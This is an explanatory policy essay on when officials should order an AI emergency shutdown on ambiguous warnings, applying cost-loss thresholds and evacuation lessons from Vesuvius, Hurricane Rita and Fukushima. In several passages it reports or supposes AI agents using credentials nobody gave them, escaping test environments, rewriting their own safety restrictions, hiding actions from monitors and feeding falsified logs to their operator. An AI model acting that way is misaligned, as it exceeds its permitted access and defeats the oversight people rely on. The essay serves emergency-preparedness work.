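# When to order an AI emergency shutdown on ambiguous warnings: lessons from evacuation decisions

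## The decision, its four outcomes and the comparison with evacuation

An AI emergency shutdown is an official's order to abruptly stop an AI system or limit what it can do, because the official believes the system may soon cause serious harm. Lawmakers began seriously considering the idea in 2026, and governments have almost no practice in giving such orders. Officials who order evacuations ahead of hurricanes, floods and eruptions have faced a broadly similar choice for decades. Their record is a useful guide to AI shutdowns, although the two cases are only partly alike.

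Suppose a respected security team tells an official one morning that an AI model is logging in to outside computers with credentials nobody gave it. This could be the start of something serious or a badly configured test. The developer is investigating and hopes to know more tomorrow, but if the worst reading is correct, the damage could begin tonight. Several million people use the model, some of them in hospitals and banks. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators.

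Cutting the power is only one of the actions the official could order. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, lists milder ones. A company could throttle the model by running it more slowly, limiting the number of users or reducing its computing power. It could also disable a single capability, suspend the model, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A developer can also recall a model by withdrawing it from everyone who runs it, and a data-centre operator can close a facility. Most of these actions can be applied narrowly or broadly. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of disconnecting one chip or an entire data centre, which would cause very different amounts of collateral damage. An official order for any of these is an emergency action, provided it takes effect abruptly.

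### Four outcomes

In the simplest case, the decision-maker either acts or waits, and a harmful event either is coming or is not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Harmful event on its way | No harmful event on its way |
|---|---|---|
| Official acts | Justified action: disruption, but less harm or none | False alarm: disruption for nothing |
| Official waits | Missed event: the harm arrives in full | Justified restraint: no disruption, no harm |

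A false alarm is a warning or action after which the feared event does not happen. Such an action may still have been the right decision on the evidence. A missed event is a harmful event for which no warning or action came in time, so an order that arrives after the damage is complete belongs in the bottom row. Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm, which might be twelve hours in the case of the unexplained credentials.

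The two errors are rarely equally harmful. The cost-loss ratio is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. It determines the threshold probability, which is the probability of the event above which acting has the lower expected cost. To avoid working this out during an emergency, an official can adopt a trigger, a condition written down in advance that calls for a stated action when it is met. The decision to lift an emergency action is called the stand-down. In the longer run, false alarms can also make people respond less to later warnings, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

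Arguments about false alarms often contain simple arithmetic mistakes. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 credible reports of danger from AI systems concern a system that is about to do serious harm. All the counts in this example are invented.

| | Real danger | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official acts | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Official waits | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Officials acted 65 times, and 49 of those actions were needless. The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event followed, is therefore 49 out of 65, or about 75%. But officials acted in only 49 of the 980 harmless cases, or 5%, which forecasters call the false alarm rate. The two names are easy to confuse and both figures are correct, so a critic can quote the 75% and a defender the 5% about the same officials in the same year.

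Most of the gap comes from the base rate, which is how often the event happens in comparable situations, before considering the present signal. Here it is 2%. If it were 20% and officials were just as careful, they would act on 160 real dangers and 40 harmless cases. The false alarm rate would still be 5%, but the false alarm ratio would fall to 20%. A better measure of their judgement is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a signal is if the danger is real than if it is not. These officials decided to act in 80% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the harmless ones, so their likelihood ratio is 16. They distinguish real dangers from harmless cases well, but most of their alarms are still false when the danger is rare.

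### Judging the decision by what the official knew

In the invented table, the danger is real about one in four times that officials act. Suppose a day's shutdown costs $10 million and would avert harm worth $1 billion. Acting then saves roughly $250 million on average for $10 million, so the official should act every time. The official will still look foolish three times out of four, while a colleague who waits on the same reports will usually look prudent until the harm occurs.

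Psychologists use the term outcome bias for the habit of judging decisions by their results. It is fairer to judge a decision by what the official knew, or could have found out in the time available, and by how much harm each possible error would have done. By that standard, an official who ignores a strong report has decided badly even if no harm follows.

Judging a decision by what was known at the time requires a timestamped record, because people misremember their doubts once they know the answer. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They examined whether their proposed criteria would have called for escalation in each of ten AI incidents, at which step, and on what evidence available at that point.

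### What carries over from evacuation

The same four outcomes apply to an evacuation. A county official watching a hurricane can evacuate the coast for a storm that turns away, or wait for a better forecast and find the roads too full to use. Time is short in both settings because options run out while the information is still improving. The AI case may be more extreme. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that some incidents could unfold too quickly for people to make a decision, and recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental failures, modeled on the trading halts that stock exchanges use.

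In both settings, experts estimate the danger and officials decide what to do. A meteorologist gives the odds, and a mayor or governor signs the order. With AI, however, the estimate may come from the company whose product is under suspicion. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated crises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves and had to rely on the developer's account. Acting against the developer also meant acting against a firm the state had publicly funded. A weather service has no commercial stake in the storm it forecasts, so the comparison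 holds here only if a government has its own technical staff who can check the company's claims.

### Where the comparison fails

Officials dealing with AI have nothing like the long archive of past storms that forecasters can compare a new storm with. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) doubt that likelihood estimates can work for this class of risk at all. They point out that expert timelines for advanced AI differ by orders of magnitude and that new capabilities can emerge abruptly. Even a well-documented hazard can mislead planners. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners preparing for one did not anticipate the symptomless transmission of COVID-19.

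In November 2026 the Governor of California cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed in July that two of its own models had escaped, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Officials can now count escapes, but the figure they need is how often an escape leads to grave harm. A weather office with records of dozens of tropical storms but hardly any landfalls would have much the same problem.

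Unlike a storm, an AI system might change course in response to what the authorities do. In a scenario that Colgan and colleagues work through, an AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while supplying falsified logs to the firm that runs it, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing. Under those conditions, an absence of warnings is weak evidence of safety, and waiting for better information gives the system more time to prepare. But not all loss of control is adversarial. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, where a system works against the response, from accidental loss of control, where the trouble stops once someone breaks the link between the interacting systems. Evacuation is a decent model for accidental loss of control. For the adversarial kind, a bomb threat is probably a closer comparison than a hurricane, since somebody may be watching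 what the authorities do.

A developer can shut down the model it runs itself, but other copies can keep running on infrastructure it does not control. Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the places that could host a copy are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could train it. In the second half of the European exercises, the organisers introduced a rival model of equal ability that anyone could download, and the officials lost the leverage they had held over a single developer. The British government rejected proposals for a last-resort shutdown power in September 2026, and the Cabinet Office explained that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*).

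The table of four outcomes leaves out the possibility that acting fails to prevent the harm. This is a fair approximation for an evacuation, because people who have left the flood plain are safe from the flood and officials can usually find out who stayed. But an official who shuts down only one copy of a model may cause all the disruption of a shutdown, and the harm may still occur.

Finally, an evacuation does not affect the hurricane, so within days everyone can see whether it came. A shutdown removes the source of the danger, so one that prevented a disaster looks the same from outside as one that prevented nothing. This makes the top row of the table hard to fill in, even years later, and any future count of AI false alarms will be less reliable than the counts for storms. Investigators may recover part of the answer from the system itself. That is a good argument for a provision in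 the US House of Representatives bill that requires a company receiving an order to preserve the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and its telemetry.

### No agreed threshold for action

Evacuation plans often tie an order to something measurable, such as the height of a river at a gauge. In July 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Developers' safety frameworks took no consistent approach to escalation, and experts did not agree on the best warning signs. *AI Emergency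 Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already urged the US government to specify the "triggers" that would activate its emergency plans.

The finding largely held through 2026. Officials in exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran lacked clear triggers and spent time arguing over what they were facing when they needed to respond. The exercises simulated criminal misuse, so they are indirect evidence about loss of control, but a less familiar emergency would probably not go more smoothly. In August, Mengesha and colleagues reported that developers' published thresholds still differed substantially and that there was no reliable way to confirm that a model had crossed one. In June, the US government had forced the suspension of two Anthropic models "without a doctrine for when that's justified", in the words of Small Wars Journal (2026).

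Some thresholds now exist on paper, mostly for reporting incidents. Gomez and colleagues examined the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They found that the thresholds in both laws mostly require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a reportable critical incident only when death, injury or property damage results. They found one clause that applies without confirmed harm, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. They propose immediate escalation for three conditions, whether or not harm has followed: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of weights, and loss of control by the developer. Their own criteria proved far from infallible on ten test incidents, producing five escalations and two lower-level alerts.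 The single loss-of-control case received only a lower-level alert, and the criteria excluded a case in which people had failed to pass on a credible warning.

The House bill goes beyond a reporting duty and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order action. It covers unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and also some conduct that has hurt nobody, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitor. But the secretary must first determine that such an incident "has occurred", which is hard to do on the basis of an ambiguous report. California's plan to let the state order an immediate shutdown is also still a recommendation. China may have gone furthest in ordinary emergency planning. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and in September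 2025 a national technical committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services.

The decision is harder partly because people define loss of control differently. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of the term. Gruetzemacher adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The House bill requires only that a system pursue, outside testing, a goal its developer or operator did not intend. If an agent rewrote its own safety restrictions in pursuit of such a goal and its operator regained control within an hour, the incident would meet the bill's definition but fall far short of the one Gruetzemacher uses.

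## Setting the threshold from the costs of both errors

Officials have no agreed threshold for ordering a shutdown, but they can work one out from the costs of acting needlessly and of waiting too long. Meteorologists have used this method for about a century. Anders Ångström, a Swedish meteorologist, published an early version in 1922, and Allan Murphy and Richard Katz later helped make it a standard way to judge a forecast's value to its users.

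### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a road authority can grit its roads for a cost C, and will suffer a loss L if it does nothing and ice forms. If the probability of ice is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while gritting always costs C. So the authority saves money in the long run by gritting whenever p is greater than C/L, its cost-loss ratio.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of this ratio from earlier studies, including 12.5% for gritting roads in winter, 3% for drying raisins and 2% to 5% for orchard owners. If an orchard owner and a road authority both put the chance of damaging weather at 10%, the orchard owner therefore has reason enough to act, but the road authority does not.

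This version assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, which would be optimistic for an AI shutdown. Let r be the share of the loss that acting averts. An official who acts pays C and, if the event comes, still suffers the remaining (1 − r)L. Acting has the lower expected cost when

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C/(rL)

A false alarm may also bring costs that a justified action would not, such as lost trust. Call these K. The official pays K only if no event was coming, which has probability 1 − p, so the comparison becomes

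C + (1 − p)K + p(1 − r)L < pL

and the threshold rises to

p > (C + K)/(rL + K)

Richardson also gives a general formula for any four costs, one for each combination of action and outcome. With the costs above, it gives the same threshold.

The same calculation applies to the AI model that is logging in to outside computers with credentials nobody gave it. Suppose, using invented figures, that shutting it down for a week would cost its users and developer $3 billion, and that it would cause $300 billion of damage if the worst reading of the report is correct. The shutdown would avert only half of that damage, because copies are running elsewhere. The threshold is then $3 billion divided by $150 billion, or 2%. If a false alarm would cost a further $3 billion in lost trust, the threshold rises to $6 billion divided by $153 billion, or about 3.9%.

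| Invented AI case | Attack on its way | No attack on its way |
|---|---|---|
| Official acts | C + (1 − r)L = $153 billion | C + K = $6 billion |
| Official waits | L = $300 billion | 0 |

The trust lost in a false alarm nearly doubles the threshold because it is as large as the cost of the shutdown itself, even though it is only a hundredth of the possible damage. Failing to act before a real attack can destroy trust too. If that loss cost the government $30 billion on top of the damage, the threshold would fall back to about 3.3%. An official who counts only the trust lost in false alarms will therefore wait too long.

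The value of r matters just as much as the size of the loss. If the shutdown would avert only a tenth of the damage, the threshold before counting lost trust would be 10% instead of 2%. If it would avert less than a hundredth, no probability would be high enough to justify acting. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for strong intervention can weaken over time, because measures may no longer work by the time officials understand a problem well. They compare this to lockdowns, which do most good before a disease has spread widely. In the formula, r falls with delay, so an official who acts late needs a higher probability than one who acts early.

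### Why most actions near the threshold are false alarms

At a probability of exactly 2%, the attack comes in two of every 100 cases, and the other 98 are false alarms. An official who shuts the model down in all 100 breaks even, spending $300 billion to avert two losses of $150 billion each.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same arithmetic to Aesop's fable. They suppose that answering a call costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is $60 to $600, or 10%, so the boy should call out when the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, even though up to 90% of his calls may be false. In the fable, the villagers lose patience after two or three false alarms. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* retells the story with a boy who announces the odds each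 time, and the villagers still call him an alarmist when no wolf appears.

In the AI case, at most 98 in 100 shutdowns would be false alarms, and the share would be lower because some reports will have probabilities well above the threshold. If every probability from zero to 100% were equally common, only 49% of shutdowns would be false alarms. But for rare events, low probabilities are far more common than high ones. Roulston and Smith represent this with an exponential distribution, in which the number of forecasts falls steadily as the probability rises. If reports followed that distribution with an average probability of 2%, about 96% of shutdowns would be false alarms.

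A run of false alarms is weak evidence against an official. An official who estimates risks accurately and acts each time the risk is 2% has an even chance of producing 34 false alarms in a row. An alarmist who estimates 2% when the risk is really 0.2% has a 93% chance of the same run, so the run isn't good evidence that the official's estimates are accurate either. A reviewer would learn more by checking the official's estimates for smaller, more common incidents against what happened.

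Some policies do produce too many false alarms. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the conditions under which acting on warnings costs less than never acting. These conditions are hard to meet for very rare events. For example, the officials in the earlier invented table had a likelihood ratio of 16. With a 2% threshold, acting on their judgement would cost more than never acting if fewer than about 1.3 in 1,000 reports were real.

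Setting a threshold for public warnings is harder because people can ignore them. Roulston and Smith model a public that complies less when more warnings prove false, and find that forecasters should then warn only when the probability is above the cost-loss ratio. In one version the ratio is 1% but the best warning threshold is about 30%, and using it cuts expected costs by more than half. That version assumes that confident forecasts are fairly common and the public is only mildly intolerant of false alarms. When confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant, raising the threshold saves less than 5%. The case for raising it is probably weaker still for an order to a data-centre operator, because compliance does not depend on millions of people deciding whether to obey.

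### Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei

Volcanologists have applied the cost-loss rule to a choice much closer to an AI shutdown, between disrupting a large population now and risking a disaster. In *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, Woo (2008) expressed the criterion in terms of the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the order. In *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, Marzocchi and Woo (2007) combined the approach with probability forecasts for Vesuvius, using an emergency exercise as an example. They wanted scientists to settle the rules while the volcano was quiet, so that others could examine them and nobody would be under pressure.

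Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, explain the calculation in full. Suppose N people evacuate, each at an economic cost R. A share E of them would otherwise have died, and the authorities value each life saved at V. The evacuation costs NR and would save lives worth ENV, so the number of people cancels out and the threshold is

R/(EV)

For an evacuation lasting three months, Marzocchi and Woo put R at about €8,000, based on Italy's output per person. They inferred V from VesuVia, a scheme in which the Italian authorities offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 per person, to move permanently out of the zone closest to the volcano. Someone who stayed had roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption over the next forty years. Paying €8,600 to remove a 1% risk of death implies that a life is worth about €860,000, and Marzocchi and Woo took €800,000 as a reasonable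 minimum.

The remaining term is E, the fraction of the population who would owe their lives to an evacuation. The deadliest threat at Vesuvius is a pyroclastic flow, a fast-moving avalanche of hot gas and ash. Simulations indicated that a flow would cover 10% to 20% of the surrounding area. Some residents would still be there when it arrived, so Marzocchi and Woo estimated E at about 10%. Dividing €8,000 by a tenth of €800,000 gives a threshold of 10%. They note that a scientist would regard a 10% chance as low confidence, while a resident might find even 5% intolerable.

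Nobody knows where the next vent will open in Campi Flegrei, a broad volcanic depression near Naples, so Marzocchi and Woo divided the map into squares a kilometre wide. They would evacuate a square if the chance of a pyroclastic flow reaching it within a month was above 1%. Their threshold for Vesuvius is ten times as high because it applies to the chance of an eruption, which would kill perhaps one resident in ten, whereas a flow that reached a particular square would kill almost everyone in it. In both places, people should leave when leaving has about a 1% chance of saving their lives.

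An official dealing with AI could easily confuse the chance of an escape with the chance of the $300 billion loss. If one escape in ten leads to that loss, a 2% threshold for the loss corresponds to a 20% threshold for an escape. An official who shut the model down at a 2% chance of escape would be acting on a 0.2% chance of the loss.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the inputs. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) compares the cost of evacuating with the expected loss from staying, and expresses the result as a break-even probability of death. It gives four thresholds for the volcanic field under Auckland. The lowest is 0.275%, for a one-month evacuation with a life valued at NZ$4.46 million, and the highest is about 2.05%, for three months at NZ$1.8 million. The highest is more than seven times the lowest because of the evacuation's length and the value placed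 on a life, not because of any disagreement about the volcano.

### Who pays for each error

The cost-loss rule adds up costs that fall on different people. Marzocchi and Woo give every life the same minimum value, but they note that evacuation costs visitors much less than residents. A tourist can go home, while a resident may lose months of income. They also suggest that giving evacuees food or a living allowance lowers the cost of an evacuation, and therefore the threshold. An allowance does lower the cost to evacuees, but mostly by moving it to taxpayers, so the cost to society as a whole changes little. It could still lower the threshold by persuading more people to leave in time.

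In the AI case the difference is larger. The $3 billion falls on the developer and the model's users, while most of the $300 billion may fall on people who have never used the model. Suppose the developer would lose $1 billion in revenue from a shutdown and expects to pay at most $10 billion of the damage. If it counts only its own money, and we still assume that a shutdown averts half the loss, it should wait until the probability reaches 20%.

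Governments can reach different thresholds for the same reason. A country that would suffer all the disruption but only a fifth of the damage would have a threshold of 10%, while one that would suffer all the damage but only a fifth of the disruption would have a threshold of 0.4%. These governments and the developer could accept the same estimate of the danger and still disagree about what to do. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to a company that would bear little of the damage, but a national government may also take a narrow view of the costs.

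### Putting a value on deaths

Although many people object to pricing a life, any shutdown threshold implies a price, even if no one discusses it. A shutdown with a 2% chance of saving 15,000 people would save 300 lives on average, so an official who refuses to spend $3 billion on it is declining to pay $10 million per life.

The value placed on a life can decide whether a warning justifies a shutdown. Suppose the $300 billion loss consists entirely of 30,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. At $1 million each, which is closer to the minimum that Marzocchi and Woo used for Vesuvius, the loss falls to $30 billion and the threshold rises from 2% to 20%. The value placed on a life would matter much less if most of the loss were property damage.

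A shutdown could also kill people, for instance in hospitals that rely on the model. Those deaths belong in C, valued the same as the deaths the shutdown would prevent. If deaths make up nearly all the costs on both sides, the value of a life cancels out, so a shutdown that would cause 300 deaths and might avert 15,000 has a threshold of 2%. The volcano formula omits deaths caused by the evacuation itself, so an official deciding on an AI shutdown should not use it unchanged.

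### Very large losses

The rule can become unworkable when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose an AI system might cause $1,000 trillion of damage, several times the annual output of the world economy, and that a shutdown would still cost $3 billion and avert half the loss. The threshold probability is then six in a million. An official could rarely show that the probability of damage after a credible report was lower than that, so one who received 1,000 such reports a year might order 1,000 shutdowns, at a cost of $3 trillion.

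The possibility of such losses should be taken seriously. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI systems are prone to cascading failures, in which damage spreads from one connected system to another, and that the worst outcomes could be rare and extremely large. But nobody can reliably tell a six-in-a-million chance that such an outcome will occur from a six-in-a-billion chance, and the decision depends on the difference.

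The official also has to consider whether a shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, for example by disabling a system that was defending against attacks or by pushing users towards a less safe model. With $1,000 trillion at stake, an extra three-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster has the same expected cost as the whole $3 billion disruption. When possible losses are this large, the result depends on small increases or decreases in the chance of disaster that nobody knows how to estimate, so the size of the losses does not automatically favour acting.

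The basic rule minimises average cost, which suits a road authority that faces the same decision on many winter nights. But a government may face a catastrophic AI incident only once, and might not recover from a wrong decision. Richardson shows that a decision-maker who is especially worried about the largest loss should act at a lower probability than the cost-loss ratio, and suggests that most forecast users are probably like this.

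In Stephenson's example, a forecaster makes 30 forecasts of an event that happens one time in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 10%. Average losses are lowest when the forecaster warns in 8% of the cases where nothing happens. To keep the total loss low even in unusually bad months, the forecaster has to warn in 23% of those cases. A government that mainly wants to avoid ruin should therefore accept more false alarms than one that wants to minimize its average losses.

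### When the figures are rough

An official might know each cost only within a factor of ten. Suppose the shutdown could cost from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the attack could do from $100 billion to $1 trillion of damage. If the shutdown still averts half of the loss, the threshold is between 0.2% and 20%.

Uncertainty on this scale is normal even in fields with a long history of measurement. *The economic value of weather forecasts*, a review of 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports, found that estimates of the benefits span several orders of magnitude even within a single subsector. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty for trust lost through repeated false alarms, and finds that a forecast's value is very sensitive to the assumed penalties and costs. In some southern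 European cities, a physics-based forecasting system was better when protection was cheap, and an AI-based one was better when protection was expensive.

If the official knows the costs only roughly but can say how likely each value is, the same rule works with the average cost of a shutdown and the average loss from an attack, as long as neither depends on the other or on whether the attack is coming. The decision is harder when experts can give only a range for the probability of an attack and cannot say which part of the range is most plausible. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear line. They recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, and prefer to err on the side of caution when data are scarce.

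There are several ways to choose when the probability is only known as a range. To compare them, suppose the shutdown still costs $3 billion, ignoring lost trust, and experts put the probability of the attack between 0.2% and 3%. The 2% threshold lies inside that range.

**Maxmin expected utility** means choosing the option with the best result under the least favourable probability, which here is 3%. Waiting would then cost $9 billion on average and acting would cost $7.5 billion, so the official acts. When only the probability is uncertain, this method amounts to comparing the top of the range with the threshold.

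**Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller. If the probability is really 3%, waiting costs $1.5 billion more than acting. If it is really 0.2%, acting costs $2.7 billion more than waiting. Acting could be the larger mistake, so the official waits. Here, this is equivalent to comparing the midpoint of the range, 1.6%, with the threshold.

**A probability floor** is a probability below which the official does not act, however large the possible loss. Suppose the floor is 0.5%, and above it the official applies the ordinary cost-loss rule to the midpoint. The midpoint is above the floor but below the 2% threshold, so the official waits.

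**A sensitivity range** shows whether the answer changes across the plausible figures. Here it does, since acting has a lower expected loss than waiting at 3% but a higher one at 0.2%. The official still has to decide, but now knows that the experts' disagreement affects which choice is better.

Other ranges produce different patterns of agreement. In the last row of the table, the possible loss is $30 trillion.

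| Range for the probability | Threshold | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret | Floor of 0.5% | Sensitivity range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 3% | 2% | Act | Wait | Wait | Undecided |
| 1% to 5% | 2% | Act | Act | Act | Undecided |
| 4% to 10% | 2% | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.02% | Act | Act | Wait | Undecided |

Maxmin expected utility suits an official who fears a disaster much more than a needless shutdown. However, one expert with an extreme view can determine the decision by raising the top of the probability range. Minimax regret is only slightly less vulnerable because, when the probabilities are small, the top of the range has much more room to rise than the bottom has to fall. If the experts know nothing and the range runs from zero to 100%, both methods favor acting in the invented case. An official using either method needs a rule for which estimates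 to include.

A probability floor prevents people from forcing a shutdown by naming a huge loss and attaching a tiny probability to it. But an official who ignored 200 independent threats, each with a 0.4% chance of disaster, would have a 55% chance of missing at least one disaster. Whether a threat is above the floor can also depend on how someone divides it. A 0.6% chance of an attack this week would be above the floor, while a 0.3% chance in each half of the week would be below it. A minimum standard of evidence would probably work better, because it would exclude baseless claims without excluding well-supported warnings of unlikely disasters.

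A sensitivity range is probably the best place for an emergency office to start. If it knows the costs only within a factor of ten, a 30% chance of attack would justify the shutdown on any plausible figures, and a 0.1% chance would not justify it on any, so the office would not need to argue about costs in either case. Between 0.2% and 20%, the decision would depend on which figures it used, and minimax regret is a reasonable way to choose if the experts' range is based on real evidence. Better cost estimates, which the office could prepare before any emergency, would shrink this middle zone. If it knew that the shutdown would cost $3 billion, for example, the zone would run from 0.6% to 6%.

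## What a needless or badly run action costs

The cost of acting, C in the cost-loss rule, is easier to study than the chance of a catastrophe because governments have ordered many evacuations. The evacuations for Hurricane Rita in 2005 and the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 are among the best documented. Both killed people who would probably have survived if they had stayed, and much of the harm came from poor preparation.

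### Hurricane Rita

Hurricane Rita was a Category 5 storm heading for Galveston and Houston three weeks after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Nearly 3.7 million people left the Texas coast in what *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (Baker, 2017) calls the largest emergency evacuation in US history. The storm then turned right, missed Galveston (Public Health Watch, 2026), and came ashore near the Louisiana border. The evacuation was therefore a false alarm for Houston but not for the towns further east.

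The roads could not carry so many people at once. Traffic jams stretched for hundreds of miles, according to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* Petrol stations along the way ran short, and abandoned cars on the shoulders made the jams worse. Some drivers turned off their air conditioning to save fuel, though it was hot enough for cars to overheat.

Baker attributes more than 100 of the at least 119 deaths from Hurricane Rita to the evacuation. The evacuation deaths include more than 20 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire, and the Miami Herald reports that others died in accidents or from heat stroke. US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita, FL Keys, Louisiana and especially Texas* lists estimates of evacuation deaths ranging from 60 (Texas House of Representatives) to 107 (Houston Chronicle). The counts probably differ because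 it is hard to tell whether a frail person who died in a traffic jam would have died anyway.

Evacuating may still have been the right decision despite the death toll. About 100 deaths among 3.7 million people is one in 37,000. If a direct hit would have killed one in 1,000 of them had they stayed (an invented figure), evacuating would have prevented 3,700 deaths and caused 100. Counting only lives, it would then have been worth ordering if the probability of a direct hit was above 2.7%. Halving the deaths on the road would have lowered that threshold to about 1.4%.

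Texas tried to make evacuations less harmful. It prepared a plan to open all highway lanes, including inbound ones, to departing traffic, as The Texas Tribune's *Road to Rita* describes. The state's transport department also chose 82 sites for real-time traffic counters but lacked the $23 million to buy them, according to Risk and Resilience Hub's *Evacuation Planning In Texas Before and After Hurricane Rita*. Baker finds that the changes led to better outcomes in later storms. However, ten years after Rita, The Texas Tribune's *A New Generation Suffers, Survives and Makes Ready* found that road improvements had not kept pace with population growth.

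Houston's leaders did not order an evacuation before Hurricane Harvey in 2017, partly because they remembered Rita, according to the Miami Herald. "You literally cannot put 6.5 million people on the road," the mayor said. If officials have no safe way to evacuate a city, they may have to leave people in place even when the danger is high.

### Fukushima

On 12 March 2011 the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors and allowed them to leave voluntarily. The number of evacuees peaked at about 160,000, according to Fukushima Prefecture.

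Hospital patients fared worst. More than 50 died during or soon after the evacuation, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*. The move had interrupted their medical care, and they had not received dangerous doses of radiation. Of the patients moved from a selected group of hospitals, 48% had died by the end of the year. Many were already seriously ill, so the evacuation cannot account for all of those deaths.

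*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covers 328 residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma. All five homes were outside the compulsory evacuation zone but evacuated because supplies were running out and staff feared radiation. Seventy-five residents died in the months that followed, a death rate 2.68 times as high as before the disaster.

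The results varied greatly between homes. Three homes evacuated at least 300 kilometres without government support. At their destinations, residents slept on thin floor mattresses and medical supplies stopped for three days. Another home had its own medical service, suitable vehicles and government help. It moved its residents once, and their death rate did not rise. The fifth home also had good vehicles and government help, but its death rate nearly quadrupled, perhaps because its residents needed more intensive care. Preparation probably saved lives, although five homes are too few to say how many.

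*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation … Higher than the Radiation Risk?* (Murakami, Ono and colleagues, 2015) compares the harm from evacuating with the harm from radiation, measured in days of lost life expectancy. It covers 191 residents and 184 staff at three of the Minamisoma homes. The residents lost about 11,000 days in total to the rapid evacuation, or 58 days each. If residents and staff had stayed three months longer, they would have lost a combined 27 days to radiation, or less than two hours each.

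The earthquake and tsunami would have shortened some lives even without an evacuation. From data on nursing homes in nearby Soma that did not evacuate, Murakami and colleagues estimated that these effects account for only about 880 of the 11,000 days of life lost. Even a radiation dose of 100 millisieverts, the top of the range that international guidelines use for emergencies, would have shortened lives by only 5,800 days.

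The comparison relies on knowledge of the dose that the homes did not have when they left. In March 2011 nobody knew whether the reactors would get worse, and Murakami and colleagues do not blame the homes for leaving. They did not estimate how many residents would have died in a slower, better-prepared evacuation. They mainly conclude that there was surprisingly large scope to make the evacuation safer.

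Japan officially counts a death as disaster-related if the strain of the disaster or of life as an evacuee made an injury or illness fatal. By the end of 2025, Japan's Reconstruction Agency had counted 2,350 such deaths in Fukushima, out of 3,810 nationwide (*東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数*, 2026). In Fukushima, 2,112 of the dead were over 65. Some had fled the earthquake or tsunami rather than the radiation. But Miyagi, a neighbouring prefecture that the tsunami hit harder, recorded only 932, so the nuclear evacuation probably caused many of Fukushima's disaster-related deaths.

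The true figure may be higher. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) explains that the authorities count a death only if the family applies for and receives condolence money. Japan also has no uniform criteria for which deaths qualify.

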